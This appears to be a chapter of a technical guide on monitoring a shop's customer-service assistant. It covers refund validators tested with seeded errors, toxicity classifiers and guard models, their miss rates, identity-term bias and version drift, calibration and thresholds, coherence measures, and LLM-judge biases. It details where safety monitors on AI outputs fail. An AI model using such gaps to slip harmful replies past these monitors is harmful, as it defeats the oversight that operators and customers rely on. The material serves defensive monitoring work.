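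In AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator*, the check is a function that the customer hosts on AWS Lambda, and it can call other systems to look up values, for example in an order database. The function can run for up to five minutes and returns a label, with an optional score and explanation. If it fails, it can return an error code instead of a score.

Microsoft's version, still in preview, cannot look up the order's price live. *Custom evaluators (preview)* explains that the code runs without network access, so the shop would have to include the price in the data it submits. If the code crashes or times out, Microsoft records a score of 0.0 and marks the item as an error. A dashboard that averages the scores without removing these items would show a fall in quality even if only the validator had failed.

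In Databricks, a data platform company's product, a developer registers a check, called a scorer, and then starts it with a sampling rate. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* recommends scoring all records for safety and security, and 5% to 20% for expensive checks such as complex LLM judges. A custom scorer has to contain all its own imports, because the service copies the function and runs it elsewhere. Databricks can also run some of Guardrails AI's validators as scorers.

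A small sample can miss rare errors. If 20 of the shop's daily refunds list the wrong order, a 5% sample will contain one of them on average, and none on about a third of days.

### Testing a validator with seeded errors

To test a validator, the shop can run it on refunds with known errors. Staff first confirm that 1,000 logged refunds are correct. A script then copies some of them and changes one thing in each copy, for example multiplying the amount by ten. The shop counts how many altered copies the validator accepts (misses) and how many of the 1,000 originals it rejects (false alarms).

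Here are invented results for three validators, with 100 copies for each type of error:

| Test set | Rules within the response | Order look-up | Item-name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount multiplied by ten | 31 flagged | 94 flagged | 0 flagged |
| Another customer's order | 0 flagged | 100 flagged | 91 flagged |
| Refund already paid | 0 flagged | 100 flagged | 0 flagged |
| Same customer's other order, same price | 0 flagged | 0 flagged | 83 flagged |
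| 1,000 correct refunds | 0 flagged | 4 flagged | 120 flagged |

A single miss rate for each validator would hide differences between types of error. The look-up misses 6% of inflated amounts, but it misses every refund on the wrong order when the two orders have the same price. The six inflated amounts it misses are all partial refunds. For example, a 2.00 apology payment on a 45.00 order, inflated tenfold to 20.00, is still less than the customer paid. To catch these, the shop would need a separate limit for apology payments.

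False alarms limit how each check can be used. At 4,000 refunds a day, the look-up would wrongly stop about 16, which staff can handle. The item-name check would wrongly stop about 480, so it should not block payments by itself, but it could still help choose which refunds to send to a second model.

Staff should read the false alarms too, because they often reveal a simple fault. Suppose the look-up's four false alarms all include return postage, which the shop's database stores separately from the order price. Guardrails AI's sample validator for rude words has a similar fault. It searches for "butt" anywhere in the text, so it would flag a reply about pressing the button on a kettle.

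Past failures make better test cases than imagined ones. The Structured Output Benchmark has useful examples of both errors and harmless differences. A good validator should flag "25 to 35" when the correct value is "15 to 35 years", but accept an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". It also helps to test values right at a limit. If a validator subtracts prices as floating-point numbers, 0.30 minus 0.10 comes out slightly below 0.20, and a correct refund of 0.20 fails. The function above avoids this by working in whole pence.

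A perfect result on 100 seeded errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a validator that misses 3% of such errors would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the mistakes someone thought to insert. An invented discount code, for example, would not appear in the table, so staff still need to read a random sample of real responses.

Some seeds should go through the live system, with payments switched off for a test account, because a validator that never runs reports no failures, just as it would if every output were correct. Databricks lists a filter that matches none of the real records as one reason a scorer may not run.

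### Keeping the validator and the prompt in step

If the shop edits the assistant's instructions so that refunds include return postage, the old look-up will flag nearly every full refund on a returned item, and the failure count will jump even though the assistant is doing what the shop asked. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because if the shop stops offering apology payments but doesn't update the validator, the assistant can keep making them and they will still pass.

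The shop can avoid both by storing the prompt, the validators and the seeded errors together and releasing them under one version number. It reruns the seeded errors whenever any of the three changes, and records the version in each log entry. The cloud services offer some protection. AWS locks a check while it is running on live traffic, so a developer has to stop or copy it before making changes. Databricks' *Production quality monitoring* describes scorers as immutable, so an update creates a new copy.

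Li also recommends logging each output with the validator's decision, for use in later tests. Before releasing a new version of the look-up, the shop can run it on last month's 120,000 refunds and list every decision that changed. If the only intended change was to allow postage, staff can read the refunds that used to fail and now pass, and check that postage explains each one.

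## Scoring outputs for toxicity

The shop can check a refund against its order database, but no database lists which replies are abusive, so it needs a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful, threatening or similar. The available classifiers cover different categories, which affects what they catch.

### What counts as toxic

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose Perspective API has scored online comments since 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes toxicity from hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion.

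Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. These lists cover much more than abuse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists instructions for violence, leaks of personal data and copyright violations, and puts insults and hate speech under "unethical acts".

Three invented replies from the shop's assistant show why the choice matters:

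- "Maybe read the instructions next time." This is rude, so it could count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition, but it isn't hate speech, and a guard model trained on serious harms may well pass it.
- "Customers from your country always claim the parcel never came." This insults a nationality without using a rude word.
- "I'm sorry the courier called you an idiot. I have reported him." This is acceptable, although it contains an insult.

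The same model can score well or badly depending on how the test defines unsafe text. Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether controversial texts count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Its developers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which uses a more permissive definition, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's headline averages use the better mode for each test set, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels.

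Differences between models can be even larger. On the English prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual test set, the guard model WildGuard scored 93.9 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 37.6. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.3 on responses from another test set, HarmBench, so a narrower definition of harm probably explains much of its low score on RTP-LX. The definition seems to matter less for responses than for prompts, since Qwen3Guard's two modes scored within two points of each other on six of seven English response sets.

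### What each instrument reads and returns

| Instrument | Reads | Returns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | A short text by itself | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity, threat, insult and others | Closes on December 31 |
| Detoxify | A text by itself | Scores for toxicity and severe toxicity, among others | Open model, available |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts and responses, including images | Safe or unsafe, and the harm category | Open model from 2025 |
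| WildGuard | A prompt and its response | Whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether it is a refusal | Open model from 2024 |
| Qwen3Guard | A conversation | Safe, controversial or unsafe; the category; whether the response is a refusal | Open model from 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy and the content | A decision and the reasoning behind it | Research preview from 2025 |
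| OpenAI's moderation service | Text or images | A flag, and scores from 0 to 1 in 13 categories | Current; OpenAI keeps upgrading it |

**Comment classifiers** such as Perspective and Detoxify score a reply without the conversation that led to it, so "Yes, they are all like that" gets the same score whether the customer asked about kettles or immigrants. The section on outputs that pass the checks discusses this problem.

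**Guard models** can read the customer's message together with the response. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard's training set contains 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, labelled under 13 risk categories. Qwen3Guard's developers used over 1.19 million examples. They trained a stricter and a looser model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then labelled the items on which the two disagreed "controversial".

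*TRACE* (2026) also lists newer guard models, such as YuFeng-XGuard, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces one built for outputs. The same paper reports that responses are harder to classify than prompts for guard models of the same size. *RealGuard* (2026) measured recall across five sets of responses and found 72% for WildGuard, 54% for Llama Guard 3 and 53% for Llama Guard 4. By this measure, both Llama Guard versions miss nearly half of the harmful responses.

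**A model that applies a written policy** lets the shop use its own definition of toxicity. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that a company can run on its own hardware. The shop could write that condescending remarks count as toxic but quoted insults do not, and change the rule later without retraining the model. The models have no default policy, so someone has to write one before they are useful.

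This flexibility does not guarantee better accuracy. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports an average F1 of 80.9 for the 20-billion-parameter version on six English response sets, compared with 81.4 for the older and smaller WildGuard. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some areas, it uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, then runs a similar reasoning model on only that content.

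**Providers' moderation services** require the least work. OpenAI's *Moderation* explains that a developer can request moderation scores along with a generated response. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically on these scores, because a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. If the moderation step fails, the response contains an error instead of scores. The shop's code has to check for this error, or it could treat an unchecked reply as safe.

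The timing of the scores also matters if the shop shows replies as the model writes them. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the full response is ready. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate version of Qwen3Guard, classifies each token as it appears.

### What happened with Perspective

Perspective was free and simple to use, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Its users included the New York Times. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training text. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will run the service until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Companies that relied on it have years of scores that are hard to interpret.

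Jigsaw normalised its toxicity scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Few applications have traffic like that, so a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of texts with that score were toxic.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. The shop's reply about the broken kettle has about 70 characters, so Perspective would score all of it. But an insult at the end of a long answer about warranty terms would not affect the score.

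The training labels did not match the public definition either. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met just one of these conditions.

The largest known problem came from updates. Jigsaw retrained the model and told users it could not announce every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When the team rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, though these two counts give 46%.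 About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

If the shop had used Perspective to track its assistant's toxic replies over those years, its figures could have fallen by nearly half even if the assistant had not changed.

The updates also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models on toxicity, among other things. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

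Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues caution that Perspective may look worse than closed competitors only because Jigsaw published more about it. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can still compare a replacement with it after the service closes.

### Identity terms, dialect and implicit hate

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Classifiers learn this error from training data in which words for certain groups appear mostly in abusive text.

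In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services for the same fault: Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2024 they sent over five million queries, using four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts. They also swapped the group named in otherwise identical neutral sentences, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black". In one dataset, 200 of the 400 texts about Jewish people were toxic, but Google's service flagged 385.

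The services also missed hateful texts that contained no obvious abuse. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a dataset of longer comments with explicit hate. It missed 75.4% in ToxiGen, which contains many machine-written statements that demean a group without slurs. Amazon's miss rate rose from 8.1% on Civil Comments to 51.9% on ToxiGen. The services may have changed since 2024, but these results suggest they are most likely to miss replies like the invented one about "customers from your country".

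Perspective also flagged African-American English disproportionately, as did some academic classifiers. If an assistant copies the way a customer writes, its outputs could be wrongly flagged as well as the customer's messages. Perspective can also miss abuse in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Researchers outside Jigsaw cannot trace the cause, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what instructions they had.

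Guard models' performance also varies between languages. In the Qwen3Guard report, WildGuard's F1 for classifying responses fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in strict mode, scored 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic.

Switching from Perspective to Detoxify would not remove these problems, because Detoxify's training data comes from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes proven bounds on how likely a model is to produce a non-toxic response, but it counts a response as toxic only if Detoxify scores it at 0.5 or more, so the bounds inherit Detoxify's errors.

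### What Safety-Flag found

Most tests summarise a classifier's performance in one number, but *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports false alarms and misses separately. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, half harmful and half benign, and had every model decide whether to flag each one. The datasets cover broad harms, moral judgements, attempts to trick a model, offensive dialogue and implicit hate. One, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

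These are some of the results:

| Model | Type | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
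| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, including a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

All four guards had lower false alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%. That average falls to about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, and two of the general models had lower false alarm rates than the Aegis guard. The guards' averages exclude the moral-judgement dataset, which they were not designed to handle.

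The guards had low false alarm rates, but they missed more harmful content when a test included harms they weren't built to detect. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset that covers many more. WildGuard had the best balance between false alarms and missed harms, but its training data overlaps with one of the test sets.

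The evidence on monitoring outputs is limited because only one of the seven datasets, BeaverTails, pairs prompts with responses. OLMo-2-7B missed 94% of the harmful items in that dataset. Most of the models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and far from the current frontier. *Omni-UBench* (2026) found that larger general models tend to moderate better. Its smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 32.3, while one with 311 billion scored 91.9. That benchmark mixes text with other media, but its results make it unlikely that a strong current model would behave like Llama-3.1-8B.

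General models can also be sensitive to the prompt. In Safety-Flag, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma-2-9B's miss rate on moral judgements rose from 6% to 46%, and its false alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%. A team that uses a general model as a classifier should therefore retest it after any change to the prompt.

Hu gives a formula for choosing between models:

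cost = (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of outputs are harmful, then with the rates above Llama Guard 3 is a better choice than WildGuard as long as λ is below about 35. If only 0.1% are harmful, that threshold rises to about 350. A company that blocks outputs automatically might therefore prefer Llama Guard 3, while one that worries about a single hateful reply being reported in the newspapers might choose WildGuard.

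### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, Hu sorted each model's decisions into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct decisions. If a model is 95% confident on average in one group but right only 80% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group.

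All six general models in the main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects much of this with a single number, T, fitted on labelled examples. It takes the log of the odds that a text is harmful, divides it by T, and converts the result back to a probability. For Gemma-2-9B, the best T was about 6.2, which turns a probability of 99% into 68%. This cut the model's calibration error from 16.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Across the six models, the error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

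The method leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it changes no labels if the model flags everything above 50%. It also keeps texts in the same order. An operator that flags at 0.7, however, would have to lower its threshold, since a text that scored 0.99 before the correction scores 0.68 after it. Hu fitted and tested T on data that was half harmful, so the corrected probabilities would still be too high for traffic in which abuse is rare.

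OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but also the highest miss rate, so good calibration does not mean that a classifier catches more.

Confidence can also help choose which texts people should read, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about and compared the error rate on the rest with the rate on all items. It fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Reading half of all replies isn't realistic for the shop, but setting aside just a fifth still lowered Gemma's error rate to 12.6%.

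### Choosing a threshold

A classifier can rank texts well and still perform poorly because its threshold is badly set. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard ranked texts better than WildGuard overall but had a lower F1. Perspective seems to have had a similar problem on ToxiGen, where it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts but flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable ones. A lower threshold would probably have caught many more hateful texts with a modest increase in false positives.

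The shop should therefore set the threshold using its own traffic. Suppose staff label a random sample of replies, as they did for unanswered questions, and find 5,000 acceptable replies and two toxic ones. The figures in this example are invented.

Two toxic replies are too few to measure recall. Qwen3Guard's developers had a similar problem, because models with safety training rarely write unsafe text. They generated it using models without that training. The shop can collect replies that customers complained about and have staff write toxic replies in the assistant's style. It should keep these apart from the random sample, which it can still use to measure how often false alarms happen in practice.

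Next, the shop decides how many false alarms it can handle. Reading 200 a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. Two hundred is 0.2% of 100,000 replies, equivalent to ten of the 5,000 in the sample, so the shop sets the threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. Because ten is a small number, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%. Most flags may still be wrong if abuse is rare, as the section on alarms explains.

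With the threshold fixed, the shop counts how many of the collected toxic replies score above it, separately for each category and language:

| Type of toxic reply | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Insult or profanity | 94 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Threat | 90 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Hostile stereotype without a slur | 41 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

Overall recall is 68%, but most stereotypes get through. The shop could use a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, with a policy written to catch stereotypes, to check replies that mention a nationality, religion or disability, rather than lower the threshold for every reply.

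False alarms need the same breakdown. Suppose the classifier flags 9 of 300 acceptable replies about prayer mats, Pride flags and wheelchairs. That is 3%, or fifteen times the overall rate. Blocking replies based on this score would withhold acceptable answers from some groups of customers far more often than from others.

Published results are easier to use when they report the share of unsafe responses caught at a fixed false alarm rate. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of 813 unsafe responses at a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, the shop would get about 5,000 false alarms a day. The test set came from Qwen3Guard's own developers.

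A threshold is valid only for the model version the shop chose it on. If the model applies a written policy, the version includes the policy text. With an open model, the shop can keep the weights fixed by storing its own copy. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, next to `omni-moderation-latest`. The dated name is safer because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

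Pinning a version does not help when a provider withdraws it or changes it without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks keep a fixed control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier models if the results have changed. The shop can likewise rescore its labelled replies after each known update, and once a week to catch unannounced ones. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a clear change in scores means that the classifier has changed and the shop has to choose its threshold again. If the shop still uses Perspective, it should score these replies before December 31, because afterwards it won't be able to get Perspective scores to compare with a replacement's.

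## Measuring coherence

A reply can pass a toxicity classifier and still be useless because it repeats itself, contradicts itself or stops halfway. Coherence is the degree to which an output is readable, on topic, internally consistent and complete. In a well-known account from 1980, the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed three conditions for coherence. *CoheSentia* (2023) summarises them as cohesion (formal links between sentences), consistency (each sentence agrees logically with the earlier ones) and relevance (the sentences fit the topic and the situation).

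Language models also fail in ways that human writers rarely do, such as repeating a sentence until they reach the length limit. For monitoring, it helps to split coherence into five parts:

| Part | Example of a failure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, in the right language | Thai letters in an English reply | Script count, language detection, perplexity |
| No loops | The same sentence eight times | Repeated n-gram share, compression ratio |
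| On topic | An answer about toasters to a question about kettles | Embedding similarity |
| No self-contradiction | "You can return it" and "We don't accept returns" | Entailment test |
| Complete | A reply that ends in "print the" | Stop reason, final punctuation, LLM judge |

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes, "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Can I return it, and who pays the postage?" The assistant might give a contradictory reply:

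> Yes, you can return the kettle for a refund. We do not accept returns of kettles. To send it back, print the

It might also get stuck and write "You can return the kettle." eight times in a row. Or it might give a fluent but wrong reply:

> Yes, you can return the kettle within 30 days, and we will pay the postage. I have emailed you a label.

The shop has shortened its returns period to 14 days.

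### Script and language

The Unicode standard assigns each letter to a script, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Thai. A validator can calculate the share of letters outside the expected script. This catches faults like the one at Anthropic in 2025, described in the section on past failures. Customers' names and product names can cause false alarms, so the validator should ignore characters that also appear in the customer's message or order.

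Spanish and English share a script, so telling them apart takes a language detector, a small classifier that compares the letter sequences in a text with those typical of each language. It is unreliable on replies of two or three words. The shop should check the detected language against the language of the customer's message, since a Spanish reply to a Spanish message is correct.

### Loops

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. *REER-PT* (2026) measures repetition as the share of n-grams that have already appeared in the text:

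repeated share = (all n-grams − distinct n-grams) ÷ all n-grams

The looping reply has 40 words and therefore 37 four-word sequences, but only five are distinct. Its repeated share is 32 ÷ 37, or 86%. The contradictory reply has 19 sequences, all different, so its share is 0%. *REER-PT* uses sequences of 13 tokens, which suits long documents, but many of the shop's replies are too short for that.

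Thresholds also depend on length. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) counts an output as repetitive if any five-token sequence makes up more than 10% of it. The wrong reply has 21 words, so any five-word phrase in it makes up 24% even if it appears only once. The shop should therefore count only repeats.

The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression divided by its original size. Compression software stores a repeated passage as a short reference to the earlier copy, so loops shrink a lot. The common compressor zlib shrinks the looping reply to less than a fifth of its original size, but the contradictory one only to around nine tenths. *LoopGuard* (2026) flags a loop when an output has few distinct tokens, compresses well and runs close to the length limit. It would not flag the kettle loop, which stops after eight copies, too far from the length limit.

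A repetition check can raise a false alarm on text that is meant to be repetitive, such as a list of opening hours. When the loop is real, a retry has a fair chance of fixing it, because *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that changing two tokens where a loop starts can prevent it. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent can loop through its intermediate steps without any sign of it in the final response, so the log needs to include those steps too.

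### Why a loop gets a good perplexity score

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a reference model. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

Here p is the probability the reference model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Garbled text has high perplexity.

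Suppose the six tokens of "You can return the kettle." each have a probability of 10% the first time. Repetition makes them easier to predict, so suppose each token in the seven later copies has a probability of 90%. The first sentence alone has a perplexity of 10, but the whole loop has a perplexity of about 1.5. If the shop treated low perplexity as a sign of quality, it would rate the loop above the single sentence.

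*Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating a text's last token just once significantly lowered its perplexity. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), adding 10, 20 and 30 copies of a text's last four tokens improved its score on one likelihood-based metric at each step. It makes sense to flag very high perplexity to catch garbled text and very low perplexity to catch loops.

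### Topic and contradiction

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but in a toy example with two, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with a reply at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with a reply at (−0.6, 0.8).

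This measures only topic. "You can return the kettle" and "You cannot return the kettle" will probably score about the same. A reply that just repeats the question will score very well, while a correct "Yes, of course" may score badly.

An entailment model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The contradictory reply has three sentences, so there are three pairs to test. A reply with ten sentences has 45 pairs, so checking long replies takes much more computation. Testing pairs also misses some contradictions. For example, no two sentences in "Parcels over 2 kg go by courier. Yours weighs 3 kg. It will come by post." contradict each other, but the three cannot all be true.

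These are the results for the three replies. The perplexity and similarity figures are invented:

| Measure | Contradictory | Looping | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters outside Latin script | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Similarity to the question | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Contradictory pairs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 1 |
| Ends with punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |

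The wrong reply passes every measure. The looping reply fails only the repetition measure, or perplexity if the shop flags low values as well as high ones. None of these measures would detect that the looping reply also doesn't answer the question about postage.

### How an LLM judge scores coherence

An LLM judge can check all five parts at once. Most judge prompts still resemble the one that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used to score summaries and dialogue. Theirs contains a description of the task, a definition of the quality, steps for the judge to follow, the text, and a form for the score. The shop's version could be shorter:

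```text
Rate the coherence of the reply from 1 to 5. Coherent means readable,
on topic, consistent with itself and complete. Ignore tone, and do not
judge whether the facts are right.
```

5: clear, answers every question, no contradictions
4: clear, with one awkward sentence
3: understandable, but leaves a question unanswered
2: contradicts itself, or stops before the end
1: mostly unreadable, off topic or repetitive

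Customer's message: {message}
Reply: {reply}
Score (number only):
```

On this scale, the contradictory reply should get a 2 and the loop a 1. The wrong reply should get a 5, because the judge does not know the returns policy and the prompt excludes facts from the score. Prompts are harder to interpret when they leave unclear whether facts count. *Position* (2026), a paper on misalignment research, reproduces a prompt that reserves 100 out of 100 for answers without hallucinations but also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. The section on harmful and wrong outputs covers factual errors.

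Judges tend to give most texts the same whole number, which hides small differences. Liu and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns probabilities of 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores per text and used the frequencies. Averaging raised the correlation with human coherence ratings only from 0.560 to 0.582, which would hardly justify 20 calls per reply in production.

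### Known biases

The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can bias a judge even when it reads only one text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges, and using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from using ten. The order of the criteria also affects scores when one prompt asks for several, so the shop should score coherence in a separate call.

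A judge comparing two texts may favour one because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no such bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also extremely consistent when it saw the same pair again, so repeating a call does not reveal this bias.

Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used only one comparison prompt and warn against generalising.

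Evidence on whether judges prefer their own writing is mixed. In *G-EVAL*, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three did neither. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right, so estimates of self-preference shrink when researchers control for quality. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference, and the judges favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves.

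A constant preference is a minor problem for the shop as long as the assistant stays the same. But if the shop replaces the assistant's model with one from the judge's family, the scores could rise without any improvement.

### Agreement with people

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 90% of replies are coherent and a judge passes every reply, it agrees with people 90% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

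kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, but this is hard to interpret without the chance level. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 84% for GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, but a kappa of only 0.46. They attribute the gap to chance, but at the chance level they give, one third, 84% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.75. Much of the difference is probably due to their raw figure leaving out ties.

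Studies of coherence find moderate agreement between LLM judges and experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with experts on news summaries using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemma 3 reached 0.50 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.59, somewhat below the experts' agreement with one another. Untrained crowd workers reached 0.02, so an LLM judge may be a better choice than cheap human ratings.

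In the same study, experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' score on only 13% and usually scored lower. The prompt told judges to penalise formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, which may explain some of the difference. Before rounding, Gemma 3's scores had a modest rank correlation with the experts' (0.25, where 1 is perfect). They carried some information, but a threshold chosen for the experts' scores would have flagged far too many summaries.

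In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a coherence judge's agreement with human raters on 360 dialogues had a kappa of 0.51, but the judge ranked pairs of systems correctly 84% of the time. Errors on single texts partly cancel out when scores are averaged, so a judge is better suited to charting weekly averages than to blocking individual replies.

Agreement between the judge and people can be much lower on other qualities. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a university policy assistant, which is fairly close to the shop's case. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, kappa was 0.40 on whether answers followed from the retrieved documents and 0.14 on correctness, which the judge graded more generously than people did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that merging several people's ratings into one label can make judges appear as good as people when the raters disagree. The shop should have at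 least two people grade the same replies, then compare how well they agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with them.

### When the judge changes

Suppose the shop's average coherence score holds at 4.5 for two months and then falls to 4.3 overnight. The assistant may have got worse, or the provider may have updated the judge, and the chart would look the same either way.

The shop can check whether the judge has changed the same way it checks its toxicity classifier, by regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-graded replies, often called anchors. If the judge's average on 200 anchors also falls by 0.2, the judge has changed. If that average stays the same, either the assistant or what customers are asking has changed.

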